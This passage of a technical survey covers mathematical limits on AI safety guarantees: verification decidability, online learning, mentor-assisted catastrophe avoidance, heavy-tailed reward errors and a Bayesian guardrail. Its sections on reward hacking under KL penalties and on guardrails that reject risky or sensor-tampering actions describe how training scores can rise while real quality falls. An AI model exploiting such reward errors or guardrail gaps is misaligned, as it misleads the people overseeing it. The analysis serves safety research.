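Gumbau Mezquita concludes that Melo and colleagues have only moved the difficulty. He agrees that exhaustive search can settle the question for any one finite structure, although the problem is PSPACE-hard for some specifications, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. But he objects that a self-improving AI could turn into any finite machine, so a guarantee must cover all of them.

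There are still infinitely many finite machines. If a system's memory has a known limit, only finitely many configurations are possible and the question is decidable again. Trakhtenbrot's theorem therefore doesn't refute the result of Melo and colleagues for a machine of known size. It does show that proving safety one size at a time will never cover all sizes, and that no general procedure can cover all sizes for every specification.

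Gumbau Mezquita also proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no procedure can tell for every program whether the next modification will keep it safe. He infers that lasting certification is possible only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. But the theorem assumes that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Suppose a system may rewrite everything except a fixed filter on its outputs, and the filter always works. The system can keep changing what it computes forever, and every version will satisfy the filter. Gumbau Mezquita fairly counts measures like this as a sacrifice of generality, but they don't require the system to stop changing.

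### What survives of the pessimism

No tool can correctly decide, for every program, whether its outputs are safe on infinitely many possible inputs. This is true even if the programs are required to halt, or to finish within a time limit that grows with the input. If both the inputs and the running time are bounded, a tool can check every case, but this takes too long for all but very small systems.

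The theorems do not rule out a tool that sometimes gives no answer. Sound but incomplete verifiers, such as interval bound propagation, already work this way. Developers can also build a system and its proof together, so that a checker only has to verify the proof. Melo and colleagues recommend building systems from components with proved properties, using only operations that preserve those properties.

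Großmann interprets the hardness results more modestly than his title suggests. He notes that they describe the worst case and do not make every restricted system hard to verify, though they do limit the prospect of a general verification procedure for open-ended use. An engineer who wants a proof therefore has to choose a system that can be verified, and computability theory does not settle how capable such a system can be.

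## Random inputs and worst-case inputs

The hardness results for program checking describe the worst program that anyone could submit. Learning theorists make a similar choice about data when they assume either that the examples are random or that an opponent picks them to cause as many mistakes as possible.

### Learning a threshold

Suppose a robot arm is safe up to some speed and unsafe above it, and a learner has to find the cut-off. Speeds run from 0 to 1. In each round the learner receives a speed, predicts whether it is safe, and then learns the answer. The learner remembers the fastest speed that proved safe and the slowest that proved unsafe, so it can mispredict only speeds between them.

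If the speeds are independent draws from one distribution, the gap soon shrinks. At most two of the first $t$ speeds are next to the cut-off, one on each side. The latest speed is no more likely than any other to be one of them, so it lands in the gap with probability at most $2/t$. A learner that guesses by coin toss whenever a speed lands in the gap makes at most about 7 mistakes on average in the first thousand rounds, and about 14 in the first million.

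An adversary can cause far more mistakes than random inputs do. It always asks about the middle of the gap where the cut-off could still lie, and tosses a coin to decide the answer. Each answer halves the gap, but some cut-off still fits all the answers so far. Nobody can predict a coin toss, so after a million rounds any learner has made about 500,000 mistakes, while the best cut-off in hindsight has made none.

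The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures how hard a class of rules is to learn from independent examples. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Cut-off rules can label a single speed either safe or unsafe. But given two speeds, no cut-off rule labels the slower one unsafe and the faster one safe, so the VC dimension is 1. A class with a finite VC dimension can be learned from independent examples.

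The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on every learner that doesn't randomise, provided that some rule in the class fits all the answers. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest tree of questions, each depending on the answers before it, in which every possible sequence of answers fits some rule in the class. For cut-offs on a continuous line, each question can be the midpoint of the interval where the cut-off could still lie, so the tree never ends and the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

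The adversary can force infinitely many mistakes because the cut-off can be any number on a continuum. If there are only 1,024 possible cut-offs, the adversary can halve the list ten times and force ten mistakes. It can't force an eleventh on a learner that follows the majority of the remaining cut-offs, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. If the cut-off is stored as a 64-bit number, the limit is 64 mistakes. The limit grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible cut-offs, so a huge finite set is much better than an infinite one, unlike in the cleaning robot example, where a million policies were almost as bad as infinitely many.

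### Adversaries with imperfect aim

After 50 rounds of halving, the gap is about $10^{-15}$ wide, and no real opponent could set a speed that precisely. Smoothed analysis, which Spielman and Teng introduced, takes this into account. In its modern form, the adversary picks a probability distribution in each round, and chance draws the input from it. A distribution $D$ is $\sigma$-smooth if, for every set $A$ of inputs,

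$$D(A) \le \frac{U(A)}{\sigma}$$

where $U$ is the uniform distribution. With $\sigma = 1$, the adversary has to use the uniform distribution itself. With $\sigma = 0.01$, it can concentrate on 1% of the line but no less. It can then halve the gap about seven times, but after that its inputs miss the gap more and more often, and mistakes become about as rare as with independent draws.

On a finite set of $N$ inputs, every adversary is smooth with $\sigma = 1/N$, because no distribution can give an input more than $N$ times its probability under the uniform distribution.

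Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty (2021), in *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries*, proved that a finite VC dimension $d$ is enough for learning against any smooth adversary, even one that reacts to everything the learner does. Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the regret over $T$ rounds is at most

$$\sqrt{T d \,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}} + d\,\ln\frac{T}{d\sigma}$$

Regret here is the number of mistakes the learner makes minus the number the best fixed rule makes, so the bound also applies when no rule is perfect.

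As $\sigma$ shrinks, the bound grows very slowly. With $d = 1$ and a million rounds, the first term is about 3,700 for $\sigma = 1$ and 5,300 for $\sigma = 10^{-6}$, so making the adversary a million times more precise adds only 41%. The bound becomes useless only when $\sigma$ is about as small as $2^{-T}$, which is also the precision the adversary needs to keep halving the gap for $T$ rounds. Haghtalab and colleagues also found classes of rules for which no learner can do much better than this bound.

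The difficult part of the proof is handling an adaptive adversary, which chooses each distribution after seeing the earlier rounds, so the inputs can depend on one another. An oblivious adversary fixes all its distributions in advance, so the inputs are independent and standard methods apply.

Haghtalab and colleagues handle this with a coupling, which generates two random processes together. Suppose the adversary spreads an input evenly over a set $S$ that makes up a share $\sigma$ of the line. We can generate this input by drawing $k$ points uniformly from the whole line and picking at random among those that land in $S$. If none do, which happens with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$, we draw from $S$ directly. Either way, the result is spread evenly over $S$. Every smooth distribution is a mixture of even spreads over sets at least as large as $S$, so the method works for all of them.

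With $\sigma = 0.01$ and 1,375 points per round, the chance that 1,000 rounds include one in which all the points miss is less than one in a thousand. If there is no such round, the adversary's 1,000 inputs are all among 1,375,000 independent uniform points.

This is enough because the learner only needs the inputs not to cluster. It replaces the infinitely many cut-offs with a fine grid, which hurts its performance only when an input falls between the best cut-off and the nearest one on the grid. If few of the 1,375,000 points fall in any such interval, few of the 1,000 inputs do. The coupling therefore extends the guarantee for independent inputs to adaptive ones, and the extra points affect the bound only through a logarithm.

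The uniform distribution is a natural baseline for speeds but a poor one for photographs, because nearly every uniformly random photograph is noise. An adversary that picks one exact small colour photograph has a $\sigma$ of $2^{-24{,}576}$, so $\ln(1/\sigma)$ is about 17,000. The bound is then useless unless the number of rounds is much larger than 17,000.

### Avoiding catastrophe by asking for help

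These bounds count mistakes and assume that no single mistake is too harmful. That assumption doesn't suit a surgical robot, from which nobody would accept 3,700 mistakes in a million operations. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a stronger claim, that an agent with a mentor can avoid catastrophe while asking for help less and less often.

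In each round $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either takes an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what to do. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, the agent's regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

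The goal is for two quantities to approach zero as $T$ grows: the expected total regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks. These limits alone imply little about any particular day. The total regret must approach zero because a small average is not safe enough. An agent with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds.

The agent never observes the payoffs, since in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened. It has to learn from the mentor's answers, and for this Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization: what the mentor would do for one input is almost as safe for a similar input. Formally, there is a constant $L$ such that, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

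$$|\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

With $L = 1$, using the mentor's answer for speed 0.50 at speed 0.51 adds at most 0.01 to the risk.

Even with this assumption, the claim is false in general. Plaut and colleagues divide the line into equal sections and toss a coin for each to decide which of two actions is safe there. The other action carries a small risk, which is highest in the middle of the section. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, $L$ is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. It must guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 wrong choices, each with an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is always safe.

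The worst-case regret depends on the number of sections. With 1,000 sections, the agent could ask about every one. With a million, each wrong choice would carry so little risk that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least 0.6. For any agent whose share of questions approaches zero, Plaut and colleagues can choose a number of sections in between that pushes the worst-case regret towards 1.

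The result holds even if the inputs are independent and uniform and the agent knows them all in advance, because the worst case is over the payoffs and the mentor's policy. As the number of sections grows, the VC dimension of the mentor's possible policies, a measure of how varied they are, grows without limit.

### One guarantee under two assumptions

Plaut and colleagues therefore restrict the mentor's policy to a class that the agent knows. They prove the guarantee for any inputs the adversary chooses if the class has finite Littlestone dimension, and for smooth inputs if it has finite VC dimension.

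The agent runs Hedge, a standard algorithm that gives more weight to policies that have matched the mentor's answers. It occasionally queries the mentor at random to keep the weights up to date. It also queries the mentor whenever it proposes an action that the mentor has not recommended for any input close to the current one. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and the distance check limits the loss from each to $L$ times the permitted distance. Multiplying the two limits gives a bound on the regret.

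For inputs with $n$ dimensions and a class of dimension $d$, the regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{dL}{\sigma}\,T^{-1/(2n+1)}\log T$$

The Littlestone version has no factor of $1/\sigma$. The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, in a million rounds the agent asks roughly 100,000 questions if the inputs have one dimension, and roughly 720,000 if they have ten.

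The bound for the smooth version is much more sensitive to how precisely the adversary can aim than the bound for ordinary learning. In Haghtalab and colleagues' bound for ordinary learning, $\sigma$ appears only inside a logarithm. In the smooth version, an adversary that can aim a million times more precisely makes the bound a million times larger, so an engineer who relies on it needs a good estimate of $\sigma$.

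The two versions differ mainly in how they replace an infinite class of policies with a finite list. In the Littlestone version, some policy on the list matches the mentor exactly on all $T$ inputs. In the VC version, some policy on the list disagrees with the mentor on only a small share of uniformly drawn inputs, and smoothness prevents the adversary from concentrating on those inputs. The rest of the argument is the same, so the second version would not expose a mistake in the analysis of Hedge or of the distance check.

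Neither version covers cut-off rules with worst-case inputs, because these rules have infinite Littlestone dimension. Plaut and colleagues handle that case with a different algorithm for one-dimensional inputs. It divides the line into intervals, asks one question in each, and splits any interval it has used many times. For a cut-off rule with $L = 1$ and a million rounds, one choice of settings gives at most about 158,000 questions and a regret of at most 0.004.

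Local generalization makes this possible. The adversary can still cause many mistakes by asking about speeds ever closer to the cut-off, but near the cut-off the mentor's two answers are almost equally safe. It is still an open question whether a finite VC dimension is always enough against unrestricted inputs.

All these results rely on local generalization, and the claim fails without it. Suppose one of 10,000 sections requires a special action and any mistake is fatal. The possible mentor policies then have a VC dimension of only 1, because two inputs in different sections cannot both need the special action. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions has at most about a one-in-ten chance of finding the special section, and it will need the special action about 100 times in a million uniform inputs.

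Both versions also assume that the mentor always answers, follows a fixed policy from the known class, and is safe enough to be worth copying. If the mentor is certain to cause a catastrophe, an agent that does the same has no regret. The agent must also be able to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones.

### Irreversible environments and agents without mentors

In the original model, regret compares the agent with the mentor on the same inputs, so an agent that steers itself into a bad situation has no further regret if it then acts as the mentor would. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place but follows a separate course. The environment is a Markov decision process with infinitely many states, some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets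 the agent.

Without help, the agent could not succeed. If one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and nothing distinguishes them in advance, the agent can only guess which to take.

The proof consists of three transfer theorems. The first turns an ordinary learner that sees every correct answer into one that sees only the answers it asks for. The second adds the distance check to make this learner avoid catastrophe. The third shows that the same agent also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. If its regret in the catastrophe model is at most $R$, it loses at most $(T+1)R$ reward over $T$ steps compared with the mentor. Roughly, this is because $R$ limits the chance that the agent's path diverges from the mentor's, and an agent that diverges loses at most one unit of reward per step. Because $R$ approaches zero, the average loss per step does too.

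Plaut and colleagues again prove the result under either a finite Littlestone dimension or a finite VC dimension with smoothness, but the smoothness assumption now restricts the environment. They allow smoothness to be measured against any fixed distribution, not just the uniform one. An action that always leads to a single state is smooth only if that distribution gives the state a probability of at least $\sigma$.

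The loss of reward and the number of questions both grow roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. With ten-dimensional states, the agent would still ask a question on about half the steps in a million-step run. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The algorithm relies on perfect detection of unfamiliar states, which remains an open problem. In their X-ray example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure of distance has to treat those two spots as far apart.

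*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) instead gives novelty a negative value so that the agent avoids unfamiliar situations. Mentors step in less and less often, and they only need to know a safe action, not to recognise every catastrophic one. The paper also proves how quickly the agent's performance converges, which earlier work on a similar pessimistic agent had not done.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent with no mentor. The agent can instead abstain for a reward of zero, or act for a reward that is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent is given one kind of input for which acting is worthwhile, and the reward changes only gradually with distance from it. If inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, a cautious agent can make its average regret approach zero.

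But careless exploration can be unsafe even when inputs are independent. Suppose the probability that an input lies further than $x$ from the familiar one is $1/x$, for every $x$ above 1. Distances above 1,000 occur only once in a thousand rounds, but the average distance is infinite. Liaw and Plaut prove that in such cases an agent that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. The guarantee therefore depends on how common extreme inputs are, as well as on whether inputs are random or chosen by an adversary.

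### Light and heavy tails in reward errors

The frequency of extreme values also matters when developers train language models on human feedback. A reward model learns to predict people's judgements of a language model's outputs, and developers then train the language model to raise its score. Because the reward model makes errors, the score can rise while the real quality falls, which is a form of reward hacking. Even if the errors are random at first, training selects for outputs whose scores they inflate.

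A common safeguard is a penalty for straying from the base model, the language model as it was before this training. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

where $U$ is the score, $\pi_0$ is the base model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution is from another.

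Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, asked whether this penalty leads to good results when the score $U = V + X$ is the sum of the real utility $V$ and an error $X$. The answer depends on the upper tail of the error. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential, so that $e^{tx}\Pr(X > x)$ grows without limit for every positive $t$. Otherwise the tail is light.

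If the base model's scores have a heavy tail and a finite average, another model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model. This other model behaves almost exactly like the base model but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous score. For example, the tail is heavy if a score exceeds $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, and light if that probability is $e^{-x}$.

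| Tail | Change to the model | Rise in average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^{-3}$ | 1% of scores above 1,000 | 15 | 0.15 |
| $x^{-3}$ | 0.001% of scores above 1,000,000 | 15 | 0.0003 |
| $e^{-x}$ | 1% of scores above 1,000 | 10 | 9.9 |
| $e^{-x}$ | 0.001% of scores above 1,000,000 | 10 | 10.0 |

As the scores become rarer and more extreme, the same rise takes less and less with the heavy tail, but about as much as before with the light tail.

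If the utility has a light tail, it can hardly change when the KL divergence is close to zero. So when the heavy tail comes from the error, the score can rise without limit while the utility stays where it was. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They prove only that such models exist. Whether training finds one depends on the training process, and they think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow large, possibly along with the utility.

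The result is more encouraging when the utility and the error are independent and both have light tails. If the utility also has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the penalty weakens. The last step of the printed proof assumes the conclusion, but a short direct argument works when the tails fall faster than every exponential, as a bell curve's do. The best model multiplies the probability of each output by a factor proportional to $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}e^{X/\beta}$. Because the error is independent of the utility, the factor $e^{X/\beta}$ doesn't affect the average utility, which rises as it would if the reward model made no errors.

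Errors still increase the KL divergence needed for a given improvement. If the utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 2 raises the average utility by 2 when there are no errors, but by only 1.41 when there are independent errors with the same standard deviation.

The tails matter in the same way if developers keep only the outputs that score above some threshold. Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the threshold rises, the average utility of those outputs returns to its value before selection if the error's tail is heavy enough compared with the utility's. The average utility grows without limit if the error's tail is light enough and the utility has no upper limit. Both results assume that the error and the utility are independent.

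The weaker assumption that the error averages zero at every level of utility is not enough, even when every tail is light. Suppose the utility follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with utility between −1 and 1, and is zero for all others. Nearly all the extreme scores then belong to mediocre outputs with large errors, and their average utility approaches zero.

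### Measurements of reward models and a different penalty

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each model, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat. Pythia's scores on random strings and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly like a bell curve. Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail.

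Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for strings with unusually high scores. Producing the top string from this search 1% of the time would raise Starling's average score by only about 0.02, at a KL divergence of 13.35. Catastrophic Goodhart requires a far larger gain relative to the KL divergence. But the search covered only a tiny fraction of the more than $10^{2000}$ possible strings. A score on finitely many strings cannot strictly have a heavy tail, so the relevant question is whether its distribution behaves like a heavy-tailed one over the range that training can reach.

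Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but they do not show that the errors are independent of the utility. Experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, which Kwa and colleagues cite, suggest that they are not. Real performance eventually fell as training pushed the score higher, which should not happen if the errors are light-tailed and independent. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty cannot by itself explain why training on human feedback has worked as well as it has.

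A developer could remove the heavy tail by capping the reward, but this can introduce another error. Financial returns have heavy tails, and a trading agent with a capped reward would receive the same penalty for every loss beyond the cap, whatever its size.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the penalty instead. They replace the KL divergence with the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha > 1$,

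$$D_\alpha(P\,\|\,Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\ln\sum_x \frac{P(x)^\alpha}{Q(x)^{\alpha-1}}$$

which charges much more for making a very rare output common. For the two heavy-tailed changes in the table, the divergence of order 2 is 11.5 and 18.4. The more extreme change now costs more instead of almost nothing.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a limit on this divergence keeps the average score finite for tails that fall at least as fast as $e^{-x^\theta}$, up to constants, where $\theta$ can be any positive number. Many heavy tails satisfy this condition, but the power law $x^{-3}$ does not. Order 2 still works for that power law because its variance is finite. For a tail of $x^{-1.5}$, the variance is infinite and order 2 fails in the same way as the KL divergence, but any order above 3 works. A developer therefore needs to know something about the tail before choosing the penalty.

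The new theorem also differs in that it limits how far the score can rise, whereas Kwa and colleagues prove in their light-tailed theorem that the real utility rises too. The evidence about real quality comes from experiments in which Zhang and colleagues gave some reward models artificially heavy tails and attacked others with specially chosen tokens. In both cases, training with a higher-order Rényi penalty kept the score closer to a more trustworthy reward than training with the KL penalty did.

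## Guarantees in the limit and guarantees after finite data

Many safety theorems establish only that a learner converges to safe behaviour as time or data grows without limit. They do not show when the behaviour becomes safe, how quickly the risk falls, or what happens in the meantime. Plaut and colleagues proved both that their agent's regret approaches zero and how fast it shrinks.

Suppose one robot causes a catastrophe on day $t$ with probability $1/(t+1)$, and another with probability $1/(t+1)^2$. Both converge to safe behaviour. The first gets through $T$ days without a catastrophe with probability $1/(T+1)$, so it has a 0.1% chance of lasting 1,000 days and is certain to fail eventually. The second has a 50% chance of never failing. A third robot that is dangerous for a century and harmless afterwards also converges to safe behaviour.

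### One sample size for every distribution, or one for each

Even a guarantee with a rate can mean two things. A uniform guarantee gives one sample size that is large enough for every distribution the data might come from. A universal guarantee gives each distribution a sample size of its own. If $P$ is the distribution, $n$ the number of examples and $R(n)$ the rate, the difference lies in where "for every $P$" stands:

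- Uniform: for every $n$ and every $P$, the expected error is at most $R(n)$.
- Universal: for every $P$ there are positive constants $C$ and $c$ such that, for every $n$, the expected error is at most $C\,R(cn)$.

Suppose a hazard appears in a share $p$ of situations, and a learner mishandles it until it has seen one example of it. After $n$ examples the expected error is $p(1-p)^n$, which falls exponentially for any fixed $p$. With $p = 0.01$, it is about 0.0000004 after 1,000 examples. The universal rate is therefore exponential, because it holds $p$ fixed as $n$ grows. The uniform guarantee has to cover the $p$ with the largest error at each $n$. For 1,000 examples that $p$ is 1/1,001, which gives an error of 0.00037. In general the largest error is about $1/(en)$, where $e$ is about 2.718, so doubling the data only halves it.

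*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) shows how much the order of quantifiers matters for learning yes-or-no rules from independent examples when the class contains rules with arbitrarily small error. In the uniform order, the error falls as $1/n$ if the VC dimension is finite, and otherwise does not have to fall at all. In the universal order, every class except a few trivial ones has one of three best rates: exponential, $1/n$, or arbitrarily slow.

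A problem can be unlearnable in one order and easy in the other. In one such problem, there is an endless list of factories, and factory number $k$ has $k$ machines. Some machines are faulty, and all the faulty ones are in one factory, but the learner does not know which factory. Each example is a machine labeled faulty or not faulty.

If each example is equally likely to come from any of a factory's $k$ machines, and a coin toss decided whether each machine is faulty, any learner has to guess about the machines it has not seen. Its average error is $\tfrac12(1-1/k)^n$ after $n$ examples. Getting this below 0.001 takes 59 examples when $k$ is 10 and about 6.2 million when $k$ is a million, so no sample size is enough for every factory. But in any one factory, the error falls exponentially for a learner that predicts a fault only in machines it has already seen to be faulty, because there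 are finitely many faulty machines to discover.

Cut-off rules like those for the robot arm illustrate when the best rate is $1/n$ and when it is exponential. If the cut-off can be any point on a continuous line, the adversary's tree of questions is infinite, and the best rate is $1/n$ in both orders. Now suppose the cut-off must be a whole number and the adversary first asks about a speed of 1,000. If the answer is "unsafe", at most 1,000 cut-offs remain, so the questions must end. The adversary can make the tree as deep as it likes by starting with a larger number, but no tree is infinite. Bousquet and colleagues proved that a class has an exponential universal rate exactly when it has no infinite tree of this kind.

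The rate becomes arbitrarily slow when there is an infinite tree of a richer kind, in which the $k$-th question covers $k$ inputs at once and every combination of answers is possible. The class of all rules on a continuous line has such a tree. Some learner's error still approaches zero for every distribution, but for any learner and any rate, however slow, there is a distribution for which the error exceeds that rate infinitely often. An engineer who knows only that the learner converges therefore can't infer anything about its error after a particular amount of data.

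Bousquet and colleagues prefer the universal order because a real learner has one source of data and can collect more from it, and because experiments often find faster learning than the uniform theory predicts. These are good reasons to use the universal order to explain learning curves, but it is less useful for certification because $C$ and $c$ depend on the unknown distribution. In the factory example, an inspector who relied on the exponential rate would have to know $k$ before deciding when to stop.

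The rate also depends on the learning method. A common method picks a rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the examples. *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* (Hanneke and Xu, 2024) shows that this method has four possible universal rates when a perfect rule exists, the extra one being $\log(n)/n$. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) shows that when there may be no perfect rule, the possibilities are an exponential rate, a rate faster than $1/\sqrt n$, and arbitrarily slow convergence to the best rule's error. *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) gives a complete theory of the best possible rates in that setting.

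### How many examples are enough

For a finite list of rules, a short argument gives a uniform guarantee with no unknown constants. Suppose a rule is wrong on more than a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs. It gets $m$ independent examples all right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. If the list $H$ contains $|H|$ rules, the probability that any such bad rule survives is at most $|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m$, as *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) explains. This is at most $\delta$ when

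$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

*Bounding Random Test Set Size with Computational Learning Theory* (2024) points out that anyone can calculate this number without collecting data or running a learner.

Suppose the list has $2^{100}$ rules, one of which is perfect, and the goal is an error below 0.001 with 99.9% confidence. Then $\ln|H|$ is 69.3 and $\ln(1/\delta)$ is 6.9, so about 76,000 examples are enough. Changing one condition at a time gives these figures:

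| Change | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|
| None | 76,000 |
| 99.9999% confidence | 83,000 |
| Error below 0.0001 | 762,000 |
| No perfect rule | 154 million |
| Every setting of a million 16-bit weights | 11 billion |
| One rule, fixed before anyone sees the data | 6,900 |

Extra accuracy requires many more examples, while extra confidence requires only a few. For the original list, dropping the assumption that one rule is perfect increases the number of examples the most. Without that assumption, the formula in *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2009) is $\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}$, which requires about 2,000 times as many examples. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only puts the error within 0.001 of the best rule's error, whatever that is.

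The figure of 76,000 also depends on the examples being independent, correctly labelled, and drawn from the same distribution as the inputs the system will meet in use. If some inputs are 100 times as common in use as in training, an error of 0.001 can become 0.1. The designers must also fix the list before seeing the data, and the learner must find a rule that fits every example, which may take too much computation.

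The last row of the table shows how to use a learner that has only a universal guarantee. The engineers train it on as much data as they like, freeze the result, and test the frozen model on about 6,900 fresh examples. If it makes no mistakes, they have 99.9% confidence that its error is below 0.001, however slowly it learned. If it fails, they need fresh examples for the next attempt and must divide the permitted 0.1% risk among all attempts.

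### A Bayesian bound on the risk of an action

These bounds limit a rule's average error. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, sought a limit on the risk of each action. In their design, a guardrail checks every action an AI system proposes and rejects it if the probability of harm might be too high. The true probability is unknown because nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. Bayesian updating turns each theory's prior into a posterior, its probability given the data. The guardrail selects a theory that is plausible and pessimistic, and uses that theory's estimate of the risk as an upper limit on the true risk.

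Their first theorem assumes that the observations are independent draws from the distribution that the true theory describes. For each action, let $\tilde\tau$ be the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Suppose that the theories can be put in a list, that no two of them describe the same distribution, and that the true theory $\tau^*$ has a prior above zero. Then, with probability 1, there is a number $N$ such that after $N$ or more observations

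$$\Pr(\text{harm} \mid \tau^*) \le \Pr(\text{harm} \mid \tilde\tau)$$

This holds because the true theory's posterior approaches 1, so it eventually exceeds every other theory's. After that, another theory can have a larger product only if it predicts more harm than the true theory does.

The theorem gives no value for $N$. Suppose the true theory has a prior of 0.01 and gives an action a 50% chance of causing harm, while its only rival has a prior of 0.99 and gives the action a 5% chance. At the start, the products of prior and harm probability are 0.005 and 0.0495, so the guardrail picks the rival and underestimates the risk tenfold. It switches to the true theory once the data favour that theory by a factor of 9.9, but someone who does not know which theory is true cannot tell whether this has happened.

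The second theorem drops independence, so it also applies when an agent's own actions affect what it observes. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior. It keeps each one whose posterior is at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and those ranked above it. If

$$\alpha < \delta \times (\text{prior probability of the true theory})$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the true risk never exceeds the highest risk that any kept theory predicts. This holds for every action and after any number of observations. In the example, with $\delta = 0.05$, any $\alpha$ below 0.0005 will do. The guardrail then keeps both theories at the start and correctly puts the risk at 50%.

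The proof tracks the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior. When the true theory generates the data, this reciprocal never rises on average, so the probability that it ever reaches $1/\delta$ times its starting value is at most $\delta$. So with probability at least $1-\delta$, the posterior always stays above $\delta$ times the prior, and the theory remains on the list.

The second theorem assumes less and applies sooner, but it is harder to use. The first requires only that the prior on the truth be positive, whereas developers need a known lower bound on that prior to choose $\alpha$ for the second. If there are $2^{100}$ equally likely theories and $\delta$ is 0.001, $\alpha$ has to be below $8 \times 10^{-34}$. A theory then stays on the list until its posterior is about $10^{33}$ times smaller than that of the theories above it, and the most alarming theory on the list determines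 what the system may do. The natural logarithm of that factor is 76.2, the same sum of $\ln|H|$ and $\ln(1/\delta)$ that gave 76,000 examples.

The first theorem's formula would not have worked here, because without independence Bengio and colleagues can show only that the true risk is at most the largest product divided by both $\delta$ and the prior on the truth. In the example this bound is 0.0495/0.0005 = 99, which is useless because a probability is never more than 1.

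The two models also differ in how they handle a faulty sensor. Suppose one theory predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when the sensors record it. The two agree about all the data as long as the sensors work, so no amount of that data can separate them. Only the second theorem allows two theories that describe the same distribution. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail is very likely to keep both, and it can then reject even the first attempt to tamper with the sensors, provided that the true theory counts tampering as harm.

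Both theorems fail if the true theory has a prior of zero. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only candidate theories are a 60% chance of heads and a 40% chance of heads. The posterior never settles, and each theory's probability comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1 infinitely often.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails in a game in which an agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps, and an explosion occurs if a reward exceeds a threshold. Over 10,000 games, the second guardrail with a small $\alpha$ rejected almost every action, which led to few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ close to 1, it rarely rejected anything and explosions were frequent. The first guardrail was about as cautious as the second with a small $\alpha$, even though its theorem assumes independent observations and the game's observations were not independent. The false assumption caused no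 visible harm in this game, but the theorem gives no reason to expect the same in other settings where the assumption fails.

Small risks add up here too. Even a guardrail that used the true theory allowed many explosions when it permitted actions with a risk of up to 10%, because 25 actions with a 10% risk each lead to an explosion 93% of the time.

### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

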